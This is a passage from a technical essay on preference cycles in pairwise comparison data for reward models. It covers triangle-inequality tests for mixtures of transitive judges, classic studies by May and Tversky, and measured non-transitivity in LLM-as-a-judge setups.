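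| Cycle used to find a Nash policy | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 2.10 | Impossible |
| Embeddings 120 degrees apart | 0.704, 0.704, 0.704 | 2.11 | Impossible |

The dice had to pass the test, because each policy's number acts as a random utility and the higher number wins. Three equal groups of Bradley-Terry judges would produce the same win probability of 5/9 on every link in the cycle if neighbouring ranks differed by about 1.42 in utility.

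When each link has probability 2/3, the three probabilities sum to 2, which is possible only if every context satisfies exactly two links. Only the rankings of the hurried, learner and trained judges do so, and each must have a share of exactly one third. This is a rare case where the pooled probabilities determine the whole mixture, provided the contexts are transitive and the shares are fixed.

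When the sum exceeds 2, the excess is the smallest possible share of judgements from contexts with cyclic preferences. Suppose a share c of the judgements comes from contexts that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the rest comes from transitive contexts. The sum is then at most 3c + 2(1 − c), or 2 + c. The probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 sum to 2.1, so c must be at least 10%. A share of 10% is enough, because the other 90% can come from contexts with the rankings A, B, C (20%), B, C, A (40%) and C, A, B (30%). Context can therefore still be useful when a cycle fails the test, because transitive contexts may account for most of the judgements.

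Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, point out that probabilities can satisfy either the triangle inequality or weak stochastic transitivity without satisfying the other. The dice satisfy the triangle inequality but form a majority cycle. If instead A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, and A beats C 60% of the time, the majorities give a clear ranking. But the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4, or 2.2, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 2. At least 80% of judges would have to prefer both A to B and B to C, so if every judge's preferences were transitive, at least 80% would also prefer A to C, not 60%.

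Sampling error makes small violations hard to detect in real votes. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, a developer needs about 244 independent votes on each pair before the excess of 0.1 equals two standard errors. Few data sets have that many votes on the same three responses.

### Why the size of a majority matters

Knowing which response wins each pair is not enough to apply the test. As Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, explain, McGarvey proved in 1953 that transitive voters can produce any pattern of majority winners, including any cycle. His proof builds the electorate from two voters for each pair. If A should beat B, the two voters are as follows:

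- One ranks A first and B second, followed by the other responses in some order.
- The other ranks those other responses first, in the reverse order, followed by A and then B.

Both voters prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Adding two such voters for every pair produces the required winners. For the cycle of A, B and C, this gives six voters, two with each of the rankings held by the hurried, learner and trained judges.

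With n responses, this construction uses n(n − 1) voters and each winner leads by only two votes, so the majorities shrink as n grows. The winning share is 67% for three responses, 55% for five and about 51% for ten. According to *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026), Stearns later reduced the number of voters to n + 2, and Erdős and Moser showed that the number needed grows in proportion to n / log n.

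Each voter in these results can stand for one of several equally common contexts, so the results also show how few contexts can explain a pattern of winners. Three voters can produce every pattern on up to seven responses. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan show that five voters can produce every pattern on up to twelve responses, but not every pattern on 22. A developer who has only the majority winners can therefore usually explain them with a context variable that has three or five values, even if that variable had nothing to do with the votes.

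### More than five responses

With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a full set of preference probabilities, one for each pair, is a point with that many coordinates. A ranking is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Mixing rankings in fixed shares gives a weighted average of their points, and the set of all such averages is the linear ordering polytope. (A polytope is a flat-faced solid, such as a cube, in any number of dimensions.) A fixed mix of transitive contexts can explain a set of probabilities if and only if their point lies in this polytope.

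For three responses, the possible sets of pairwise probabilities form a cube. Six of its eight corners are rankings, and the other two are the cycle and its reverse. The polytope is the part of the cube that remains after two triangle inequalities cut off the cyclic corners.

Song and colleagues note that for up to five options, a fixed mix of rankings can explain pairwise probabilities exactly when they satisfy the triangle inequalities and the basic rules of probability. For six or more, probabilities can satisfy every triangle inequality even though no fixed mix of rankings explains them.

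Here is an example with six responses, X₁, X₂, X₃, Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. Every judge prefers a Y to an X whenever their numbers differ, such as Y₁ to X₂. Judges split evenly on every other pair, including X₁ and Y₁. The shares around any cycle of three responses add up to at most 2, so every triangle inequality holds. But a judge who preferred both X₁ to Y₁ and X₂ to Y₂ would have to rank X₁ above Y₁, Y₁ above X₂, X₂ above Y₂, and Y₂ above X₁, which is impossible in a single ranking. The same is true of any two matching pairs, so each judge can favour X in at most one of the three. The shares favouring X in those pairs can therefore add up to at most 1, but in the example they add up to 1.5.

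Small changes to this example produce strict preference cycles. If X wins each matching pair 51% of the time and Y wins the formerly unanimous pairs 98% of the time, X₁, Y₁, X₂ and Y₂ form a majority cycle. The triangle inequalities still hold, and no group of transitive judges could produce these votes.

Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan report a related result for eight responses. For 96 patterns of majority winners, voters with transitive preferences cannot give every winner more than 65% of the vote. If every winner in such a pattern had 66%, each cyclic triple would add up to 1.98, which is within the limit of 2, but no mix of rankings could produce the whole set of majorities.

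The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of options. Doignon and Rexhep list 40 inequalities for five options, 910 for six and 87,472 for seven. For eight, there are at least 488,602,996. Of the 910 for six options, 30 require the probabilities to be nonnegative and 40 are triangle inequalities. The remaining 840 rule out combinations such as the one in the X and Y example.

There is probably no short list of conditions that works for any number of responses. Doignon and Rexhep explain why with a related problem, finding the ranking that disagrees least with a given collection of votes. The number of disagreements is a linear function of a ranking's coordinates, so its minimum over the polytope occurs at a corner, and every corner is a ranking. If a reasonably short list of inequalities described the polytope, linear programming could find that corner quickly. But the problem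 is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Doignon and Saito (2022), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, also cite a 1989 result by Fishburn and Falmagne that no finite set of simple conditions is sufficient for every number of options.

Testing a particular data set can still be manageable. One approach treats the share of each ranking as an unknown and uses linear programming to look for shares that reproduce the probabilities. This requires 120 unknowns for five responses and 362,880 for nine. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) reduces the number of unknowns by representing rankings as paths through a network. In one such network, each step of a path adds the next response to the ranking. Rankings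 that have placed the same set of responses so far meet at the same point, so nine responses need only 2,304 unknown flows. The number still roughly doubles with each additional response, but a prompt in feedback data seldom has more than nine responses.

### A stricter test when judges can decline

If judges can decline to choose, P(A ≻ C) and P(C ≻ A) no longer have to add up to 1. Doignon and Rexhep show that the following version of the triangle inequality still holds for several kinds of transitive preference that allow ties or incomparable options:

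P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1.

Suppose 70% of judges prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. When comparing A with C, 20% choose A, 20% choose C and 60% decline to choose. At least 40% of judges must hold both of the first two preferences, so at least 40% should prefer A to C. Only 20% do, so the votes fail the test. If the interface had forced a choice and the undecided judges had tossed a coin, C would have beaten A half the time. The sum around the circle would then have been 1.9, and the votes would have passed.

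This stricter test assumes that judges decline a comparison only when they have no preference. If some decline because the comparison looks like hard work, even consistent preferences can fail the test.

### When the mix depends on the pair

All of these limits assume that each context accounts for the same share of comparisons for every pair of responses. Without that assumption, two contexts can reproduce any preference probabilities. One context ranks the responses in any order, and the other reverses that order. The probability that one response beats another is then the share of the context that ranks it higher, which can be set to any value separately for each pair.

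The table shows how this works for the cycle that failed the triangle inequality with a sum of 2.1.

| Pair | Share with ranking A, B, C | Share with ranking C, B, A | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 40% | A wins 60% |
| B and C | 70% | 30% | B wins 70% |
| C and A | 20% | 80% | C wins 80% |

Preferences within each context are transitive, and they can even follow the Bradley-Terry model if the utility gaps are large enough. But this explanation would fit any other numbers equally well, because it has one free share for every pair, which gives it as many unknowns as there are probabilities to explain. A context variable that can vary freely from pair to pair can therefore explain any cycle, but it can't predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared. For example, the votes on A against B and B against C give no information about C against A.

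*Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) studies a similar model from economics, in which a person's utility depends on which of two states they are in. If the probabilities of the two states are fixed, the model predicts, among other things, that adding an option to a menu never makes people more likely to choose one already on it. Real choices sometimes violate this prediction, so the paper extends the model by letting the probabilities depend on the menu, which in a pairwise comparison is the pair being compared.

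The mix can also vary because of how developers collect data. Suppose only hurried judges compare A with B, only learners compare B with C, and only trained judges compare C with A. If the first option in each pair wins unanimously, the sum around the circle is 3. The same judges would produce a sum of 2 if every group judged every pair. Developers can prevent this by assigning judges to pairs at random. Otherwise, a failed triangle inequality may result more from the assignment than from anyone's preferences.

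### Criteria that change with the pair

Random assignment doesn't prevent the pair itself from changing the context. A judge may think about length when two responses differ greatly in length, but focus on accuracy when their lengths are similar. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (Klimenko, 2015) identifies the use of several criteria and an inability to tell similar options apart as two conditions that lead to intransitive preferences. A judge who can't see a difference on one criterion may turn to another.

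Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, propose a model of this behaviour that is much more restrictive than the two-ranking construction. Each item has known features, and all comparisons share one set of weights on those features. But judges compare two items only on their salient features. In one version, these are the t features on which the two items differ most, for some fixed number t. The log-odds that A beats B are then

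Σ (weight of f) × (A's value of f − B's value of f), summing over the salient features f.

For example, suppose the three answers about compound interest have the following feature values.

| Response | Brevity | Accessibility | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, formula | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B, worked example | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| C, derivation | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose the weights are 0.30 for brevity, 0.25 for accessibility and 0.10 for depth. If judges used all the features, the totals would be 1.7 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.0 for C, and there would be no cycle. If they use only the feature with the largest difference, they compare A with B on brevity, B with C on accessibility, and C with A on depth. A beats B with probability 0.77, B beats C with probability 0.73, and C beats A with probability 0.60. The sum is about 2.10, which is above the limit for fixed mixes, even though the judges are identical and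 their weights never change.

The model has three weights and this cycle has only three pairs, so the model could match any probabilities for the cycle. It is more restricted when there are more responses. For a fourth response with values 1, 4 and 4, it predicts win rates of 0.60 against A, 0.55 against B and 0.73 against C before anyone has compared that response with the others, and new votes could show that these predictions are wrong. The two-ranking construction could fit any new votes by assigning a new share to each pair.

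According to Bower and Balzano, comparisons can determine all the weights if and only if the feature differences that judges use together span the whole feature space. If judges use one feature at a time, every feature must decide at least one pair, because otherwise its weight cannot be determined from any amount of data.

The model also needs the features and the rule for selecting them as inputs. If the rule could freely choose a different subset for each pair, the model would again become very flexible. Bower and Balzano also assume that someone who could rank all the items at once would use every feature, and they treat that ranking as the true one. Pairwise votes alone can't confirm this when judges use only some of the features in each comparison.

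Bower and Balzano's main illustration doesn't require pair-dependent criteria either. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, people judged which of two legislative districts was more compact. District A beat B 100% of the time, B beat C 67% of the time, and A beat C 70% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require A to beat C every time. But the sum around the circle is 1.97, so a fixed mix of transitive judges could produce the same votes if 67% ranked the districts A, B, C, 3% ranked them A, C, B, and 30% ranked them C, A, B. Bower and Balzano's explanation is plausible, but these percentages don't favour it over a difference between judges.

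A context that depends on the pair also limits what a developer can do with a conditional model, because a criterion that becomes salient only when someone compares two particular responses isn't available when the language model generates a response. A user's profession or goal exists beforehand, so the model can take it into account.

### When the context contains the answer

A context can be so specific that it names the preferred response. As Pitis and colleagues point out, inferring such a context is the same problem as generating the best response to the prompt.

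At the other extreme, the reward model has no context and must predict preferences from the prompt alone. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that contexts between these extremes smoothly trade one kind of error for the other. The most useful contexts would then be those that apply to many comparisons, such as a profile that helps predict a user's choices on hundreds of prompts. A context that applies to only one comparison just puts that comparison's label in the input.

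Even a context that identifies a favourite response can't explain every cycle. If the favourite doesn't depend on which pair the judge sees, and each context gives a ranking with that favourite at the top, the shares are fixed and the triangle inequality still applies. The context can reproduce a cycle that violates this inequality only if it identifies the winner of each comparison. In the table of two rankings, for instance, knowing which ranking applied is the same as knowing which response won.

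### Fitting a cycle and finding its cause

If a cycle passes the triangle inequality, a fixed mix of transitive contexts could have produced it, but so could other processes. Suppose every link has a probability of 5/9. The votes could come from three groups of Bradley-Terry judges with utility gaps of 1.42. Or a third of the votes could follow the three fixed rankings in equal shares, while the rest are coin tosses. Or the judges could all be identical and have a weak cycle within each context. Even if the votes do come from a mix of rankings, the same person may follow one ranking on Monday and another on Tuesday.

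Developers could personalise answers for groups of users whose rankings are stable, but knowing who the user is wouldn't help if everyone changed their ranking from day to day.

Saravanan and colleagues calculate how much a pooled probability leaves open for a single pair. Score a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let μ be the average score. Let α be the share of judgements in which the annotator had no strict preference but had to choose, and assume that those choices are fair coin tosses. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance in average score between types of annotator. The pooled vote determines μ but allows any values of α and τ that satisfy

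0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

A probability of 5/9 gives μ = 1/9. If every annotator has a strict preference, τ can be anywhere from 0 to about 0.99, so the disagreement could be entirely random or entirely due to stable differences between people. Saravanan and colleagues prove that, given two populations with the same pooled probabilities, any test based only on anonymous choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

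Considering all the pairs together narrows the possibilities only a little. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so a mixture of rankings has five free shares but only three pairwise probabilities to match. If every pair splits evenly, half the judges may hold the ranking A, B, C and half its reverse, or half may hold B, C, A and half its reverse. A developer who assumed the wrong pair of groups would match the pooled votes on every pair but personalise for rankings that no judge holds. The problem is worse with four responses, which give 23 free shares and only six probabilities.

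Asking the same annotators again and letting them decline can separate these possibilities, but reliable answers may require a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues consider a rule that decides whether to personalise, treat disagreement as noise, or ask for more information, depending on whether τ and α exceed set thresholds. For one pair of responses, with both values at least 0.1 from their thresholds, about 61,000 single votes, 15,000 repeated judgements and 1,000 votes with an option to decline are enough to guarantee 95% reliability. In simulations with clearly separated cases, the rule worked reliably with far fewer: 512 single votes and at most 64 of each of the other kinds.

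### Testing a recorded context

A developer who has recorded a possible cause, such as the annotator's group or the criterion they applied, can test it more directly by calculating the cycle sum (the total of the log-odds around the cycle) at each value of the context. Under a conditional Bradley-Terry model, each of these sums must be zero, apart from random error.

When each of the three groups follows its own Bradley-Terry model with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, recording the group passes this test because the cycle sum is zero within each group. Splitting the data by an irrelevant variable, such as whether the annotator's birthday is an even date, leaves the cycle sum at its pooled value of 0.33 in both halves.

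A partly correct variable is harder to recognise because it can remove the cycle without making the preferences fit a single Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the developer records only whether an annotator has mathematical training, so that hurried judges and learners fall into the same category. In that category, A beats B 43% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and C beats A 43% of the time. The majorities rank the responses B, A, C, so there is no longer a cycle. But the cycle sum is about 0.40, which shows that the category still doesn't follow a single Bradley-Terry model.

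A nonzero cycle sum can arise because the recorded context is too coarse, because judges notice some differences more readily than others, as in Xing's explanation, or because the preferences themselves are cyclic within that context. Testing the triangle inequality at the same context value can help narrow these down. If the inequality fails, no further division into transitive contexts can explain the votes, unless the mix of those contexts varies from pair to pair. If it holds, a finer context may be worth looking for, but the votes don't guarantee that one exists.

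A cycle sum of zero doesn't prove that the context is complete either. Suppose half the judges in a group follow a Bradley-Terry model that favours A, then B, then C, and the other half have exactly the opposite utilities. The group then splits evenly on every pair, so the cycle sum is zero even though the two halves disagree about every pair.

Dividing the data also makes the estimates less precise. With 100 votes on each pair and probabilities near one half, the standard error of the cycle sum is about 0.35, which is larger than the pooled sum of 0.33 in the example. The cycle sum may therefore stop being significant after the split just because the samples are smaller. As a check, the developer can shuffle the context labels among the judgements on each pair and repeat the analysis. The real labels should predict new votes better than the shuffled ones.

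The test also requires votes on every link at the same value of the context. If judges compare A with B on brevity, B with C on accessibility and C with A on depth, no criterion has votes on all three pairs. Recording the criterion would not fix this, but developers could ask judges to apply the same criterion to all three pairs.

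## Whether cycles remain when the judge and the conditions are fixed

If context explains preference cycles, they should disappear when the judge, the criterion and the circumstances stay the same. Testing this requires comparisons of the same options by the same judge. Psychologists have collected such comparisons from people since the 1950s, though mostly about gambles rather than written answers. Researchers now also collect them from language models, in much larger numbers.

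### One choice per pair

Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

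The students preferred A to B by 39 to 23, B to C by 57 to 5, and C to A by 33 to 29. These majority preferences form a cycle, but 17 of the students also made all three choices themselves. None formed the reverse cycle, and the other 45 gave consistent rankings.

A student who picks whichever partner is better on two of the three attributes will form this cycle. The partners rank A, B, C on intelligence, B, C, A on looks, and C, A, B on wealth. The hurried, learner and trained judges in the compound-interest example had the same three rankings, but here one person combines them. Giving a reward model the student's identity would not remove the cycle. Specifying the criterion would not help either, because the student uses all three attributes every time.

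But a student whose criterion shifts between comparisons can produce the same choices. Suppose the student picks one attribute at random before each comparison, with equal probability, and judges by that attribute alone. Every choice then follows a transitive ranking, and each link of the cycle has a probability of 2/3. The full cycle has a probability of 8/27, and the reverse cycle 1/27. Among 62 such students, about 18 would form the cycle and 2 the reverse. May's counts were 17 and 0, so one choice per pair can't distinguish a stable cyclic rule from a shifting criterion.

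### Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had people make the same choices many times. He used five gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a wheel. Neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win, so Tversky expected people to compare them by prize and choose a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over e. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so the same people might choose e over a. Under this rule, which Tversky called a lexicographic semiorder, a person ignores small differences on the more important attribute and turns to the next one. As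 in Bower and Balzano's model, the criterion depends on which two options are being compared.

Tversky screened eighteen Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of the expected pattern. Each of the eight then chose between every pair 20 times, spread over five sessions. Tversky reported systematic violations of weak stochastic transitivity, in the expected direction, for most of them. Because of the screening, we cannot infer from this result how common such violations are among people in general. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) objected to the statistical test, and in their own analysis they found a significant violation for only one of the eight.

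### Testing for a mixture of rankings within one person

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, made the more basic objection that even a clear majority cycle in one person's repeated choices does not show that the person ever had cyclic preferences. Someone who holds different rankings at different moments is like a population of transitive judges. For example, a person might be equally likely to hold any of the rankings abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd. Each link of Tversky's cycle holds in four of the five rankings, so that person would choose a over b 80% of the time, and likewise b over c, c over d, d over e, and e over a.

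Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether some mixture of rankings could produce a person's choice proportions. For five gambles, this is equivalent to testing whether the proportions satisfy the triangle inequalities. They reanalysed data from Tversky and many other studies, and ran a new experiment in which 18 people chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five. Mixtures of rankings were consistent with most of the data.

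With 20 choices per pair, however, the test can detect only strong cycles. In a cycle of three gambles, a person would have to choose each gamble over the next about 78% of the time for the sum of the three probabilities to exceed the limit of 2 by two standard errors. The test would usually miss a stable cycle in which each probability is 70%.

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Michael Birnbaum (2011) objected that choice proportions discard information about which choices occurred together. The table gives an example in which three people each compare A with B, B with C, and C with A once per block of trials.

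| How the person chooses | Probability of each link | Blocks that contain a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one of the three rankings for the whole block | 2/3 | 0% |
| Draws one of the three rankings afresh before each choice | 2/3 | 33% |
| Follows the cycle in two blocks out of three and the reverse cycle in the others | 2/3 | 100% |

All three people pass the test, although one of them is never transitive within a block.

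Birnbaum also questioned the assumption that a person's choices are independent of one another and have constant probabilities. In *A Statistical Test of Independence in Choice Data with Small Samples* (2012), he reanalysed the choices of Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 participants and found that eight of them departed significantly from this assumption. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) replied that Birnbaum's tests had unknown error rates and gave results that did not replicate within the same participant.

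Birnbaum's alternative assumes that a person has one set of preferences within a block and sometimes makes errors. Each pair appears twice in the block, so the error rate can be estimated from how often the two choices differ. Suppose someone ranks the options A, B, C but chooses wrongly on 10% of pairs. They will choose A over B, B over C and then, by mistake, C over A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. They will produce that cycle twice in one block only about 0.7% of the time. A cycle that people regularly repeat is therefore much better evidence of intransitive preference than one that appears once. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) used this approach with gambles like Tversky's and found that few people repeated the predicted cycle.

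The two sides therefore disagree more about how to test transitivity than about how most people choose between gambles, since neither approach produced strong evidence of a stable cycle for most participants. This result may not carry over to feedback on language models. Tversky's gambles differ on two attributes, while written answers can differ in accuracy, length, tone, depth and other ways, so a rule such as May's can produce a cycle in more ways.

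### Cycles in language-model judges

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to compare answers, both to rank models and to label training data. Language models are easier to test than people because a researcher can ask exactly the same question many times, and the model has no memory of its earlier answers if each question starts a new session.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on AlpacaEval, a collection of varied instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers in pairs. They calculated its preference from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens naming the two answers. They presented each pair in both orders, asked twice for each order, and averaged the results. All three comparisons therefore used the same judge, instruction and wording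 of the criterion.

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate stayed between 20.9% and 22.9% regardless of how much the models differed. A judge that chose at random would form a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the answers apart and relied mainly on irrelevant features such as their position.

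Other papers report rates within this range. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for Llama-3-8B on questions from two public preference data sets. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These figures are not directly comparable, because *LFQA-HP-1M* leaves out triples in which one answer has already beaten both of the others and the remaining comparison could not complete a cycle. Leaving them out means that random choices would produce cycles in more than 25% of the remaining triples.

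These cycles largely disappear when researchers average judgements over instructions. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and found no cycle in the models' overall win rates. Pooling judgements creates a cycle in the three-group example, but here it removed cycles because they were uncommon and the transitive judgements outweighed them.

### Position bias and near-ties

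Many of these cycles come from comparisons where the judge has hardly any preference. If a judge mostly favours whichever answer comes first, averaging over the two orders gives a probability close to 1/2 for every pair. Tiny differences then decide whether each probability falls above or below 1/2, and three such results can easily form a cycle. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes substantially to non-transitivity but is not its only cause.

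A count of cycles also treats weak and strong violations alike. If a judge is certain that A beats B and B beats C, the count is the same whether the judge gives A a 49% chance of beating C or no chance. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured how far each of the three probabilities was from the one Bradley-Terry predicts from the other two. On this scale, where 0 means exact agreement with Bradley-Terry, GPT-4-Turbo scored between 0.11 and 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 0.26.

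*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) examines newer judges, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-3-12B, and separates three ways in which a triple can fail to be transitive:

- The judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
- The judge prefers A to B and B to C but ties C with A.
- The judge ties A with B and B with C but not A with C.

Most failures were of the last kind, which contains no preference cycle. A judge that cannot detect small differences will tie neighbouring items but still distinguish those further apart. Across judges, the rate of non-transitivity correlated at 0.93 with the rate at which verdicts changed when the two texts swapped places. This position bias occurred mostly on close pairs. A study that counts every non-transitive triple may therefore mainly measure how often the judge cannot separate close items.

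*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) notes that cycles are known to be ubiquitous among options of nearly equal quality. Such cycles matter little for training, because any response in the cycle is about as good as the others.

More accurate judging does not always reduce cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that judges ranked answers less transitively when they reasoned step by step first, even though their accuracy improved. This may be because written reasoning brings up different considerations for different pairs, as in Tversky's gambles. Changing the instructions does not reliably help either. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that Xu and colleagues tried six prompt templates with limited success.

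### Several orderings inside one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) explain a model's inconsistent choices the same way Regenwetter and colleagues explain a person's. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the question, using random labels for the options and repeated samples in every condition.

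Chawla and colleagues first tested whether a single set of scores with independent noise could explain the choices. Any such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so they measured how far the choices fell short of that condition and compared the result with simulated data. The shortfall was significant for every combination of model and task, even within a single prompt wording and order, so differences in wording and position cannot account for all of it.

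Strong stochastic transitivity can fail without a preference cycle, so this test does not measure how often cycles occur, though it does find individual ones. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models that allowed for random choices, and it often predicted the data better than a single set of scores did. They described each mixture by its effective number of components, which is 1 if one component has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. On the moral dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

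In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of mixture components was 1.00, although the earlier test had rejected a single set of scores in all 28. Some of the inconsistency in those eight must have another source or be too slight for the fitted mixture to detect. OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 components when comparing city populations. That question has a correct answer, so these components probably reflect different errors or shortcuts rather than different values.

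With the wording and order fixed, only the randomness of sampling can decide which component of the mixture produces a choice. A developer can record who a human annotator is, but has no such label for a component that changes from one sample to the next. The mixture may therefore describe the choices well but give a conditional reward model nothing to condition on. Because each sample is a separate choice, there are also no blocks in which to look for Birnbaum's repeated patterns. The components can be identified only by assuming that each follows a Bradley-Terry model across all 50 items.

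### What cycles cost a reward model

Pooled data cannot show whether cycles persist within a context, but they can show how much the misfit costs a scalar reward. Dong and colleagues measure this by the excess loss, which is how much worse a reward model predicts the choices than the true pooled probabilities would. Let p be the pooled probability for a pair, and let q be the average of p over all the pairs that the model's features cannot distinguish from it. For a reward r, the excess loss is exactly

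average of KL(p, q) + average of KL(q, σ(r(A) − r(B))).

The left-hand term is the embedding loss, the information lost to coarse features, and the right-hand term is the agreement cost.

In the compound-interest example, suppose the only feature is whether a response uses algebra. The formula, A, and the derivation, C, are then indistinguishable. A beats the worked example, B, two times in three and C beats B one time in three, so the model is fitted to an even split between algebraic responses and B. The cycle is hidden and the agreement cost is zero, but the embedding loss is 0.057 per comparison. Adding a feature for length would separate A from C and make the cycle visible. The embedding loss would fall to zero and the agreement cost would rise to 0.057, leaving the total unchanged.

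The cycle sum C gives a lower bound on the agreement cost. The log-odds that a scalar reward predicts add up to zero around any triple, so its errors on the three links must add up to C, and the average squared error is at least C²/9. If the reward's predictions are no more extreme than the probabilities q, a link with an error of size t has an agreement cost of at least ½κt², where κ is the smallest value of q(1 − q) among the three links. The average over the links is therefore at least κC²/18. In the example, κ is 2/9 and C is 3 log 2, so the bound is 0.053, close to the actual value of 0.057.

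Dong and colleagues used standard sentence encoders to turn each item in the Jester (joke ratings) and Sushi (sushi rankings) data sets into features. They also tested MT-Bench, which contains human comparisons of chatbot answers. There too, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of features grew, with some sign that the total was lowest at an intermediate number.

If new features only add distinctions to the old ones, they cannot make the best possible reward model worse, because a reward model can ignore them. The lowest total it can reach therefore never rises, and the agreement cost of the best reward can grow by no more than the embedding loss shrinks. If the total does increase, the cause must be how the features were constructed or how the rewards were fitted, such as gradient descent that stops early. Extra features can also lead a model to overfit a small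 sample, but that problem is separate from cycles.

The results also provide little evidence about within-context cycles. Dong and colleagues derived the Jester comparisons from each person's numerical ratings and the Sushi comparisons from each person's ranking. One person's ratings or ranking cannot contain a cycle, so any cycle in these data is an aggregate cycle. The paper's theory also assumes that every annotator has a scalar utility. In addition, a positive agreement cost does not always indicate a preference cycle, because any nonzero cycle sum makes the cost positive.

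### When aggregate cycles become nearly certain

In the standard model for results of this kind, the number of responses, not annotators, has to grow for the probability of a cycle to approach 1. Dong and colleagues instead summarise a theorem in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) as showing that this probability approaches 1 exponentially fast as the pool of annotators grows, which can make cycles seem unavoidable.

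In that model, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, every annotator ranks the responses independently, and all rankings are equally likely. With three annotators and three responses, the majority preferences form a cycle with probability 1/18, or about 5.6%. Adding annotators raises this probability only to a limit of about 8.8%.

Adding responses has a much larger effect. Divide n responses into separate groups of three. In a uniformly random ranking, the order within one group is independent of the order within any other, so each group is a fresh chance for a cycle. With three annotators,

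P(no cycle) ≤ (17/18)^(n/3), for n divisible by 3.

The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 44% for 30 responses and 99.7% for 300. The true probabilities are higher, because the bound leaves out triples with responses from more than one group.

Real annotators do not rank responses at random, and even a slight shared tendency can make cycles less likely, rather than more likely, as annotators are added. If the pooled probabilities agree with some ranking and none is exactly 1/2, the observed majorities will almost certainly match that ranking once there are enough annotators, so the probability of a cycle falls towards zero. Adding annotators removes cycles caused by sampling error, but not cycles in the pooled probabilities themselves.

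A language model can produce so many responses to a prompt that some cycle among them is very likely under almost any realistic model of disagreement. But developers usually collect fewer than ten responses per prompt, and a cycle among poor or nearly identical responses would hardly affect what a system should output. The theorem is also compatible with the view that cycles come from mixing contexts, because every annotator in the random-ranking model has transitive preferences.

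### Which data could reveal a within-context cycle

To detect a within-context cycle, a data set must include at least three options, direct comparisons of every pair, and repeated choices by the same judge under the same conditions. Ratings and rankings do not meet these requirements.

| Data | What each judge provided | Could it show a stable cycle within one judge? |
|---|---|---|
| May's marriage partners | One choice per pair | No, only a single cyclic triple |
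| Tversky; Regenwetter and colleagues | 20 choices per pair of gambles | Yes, if the cycle is strong |
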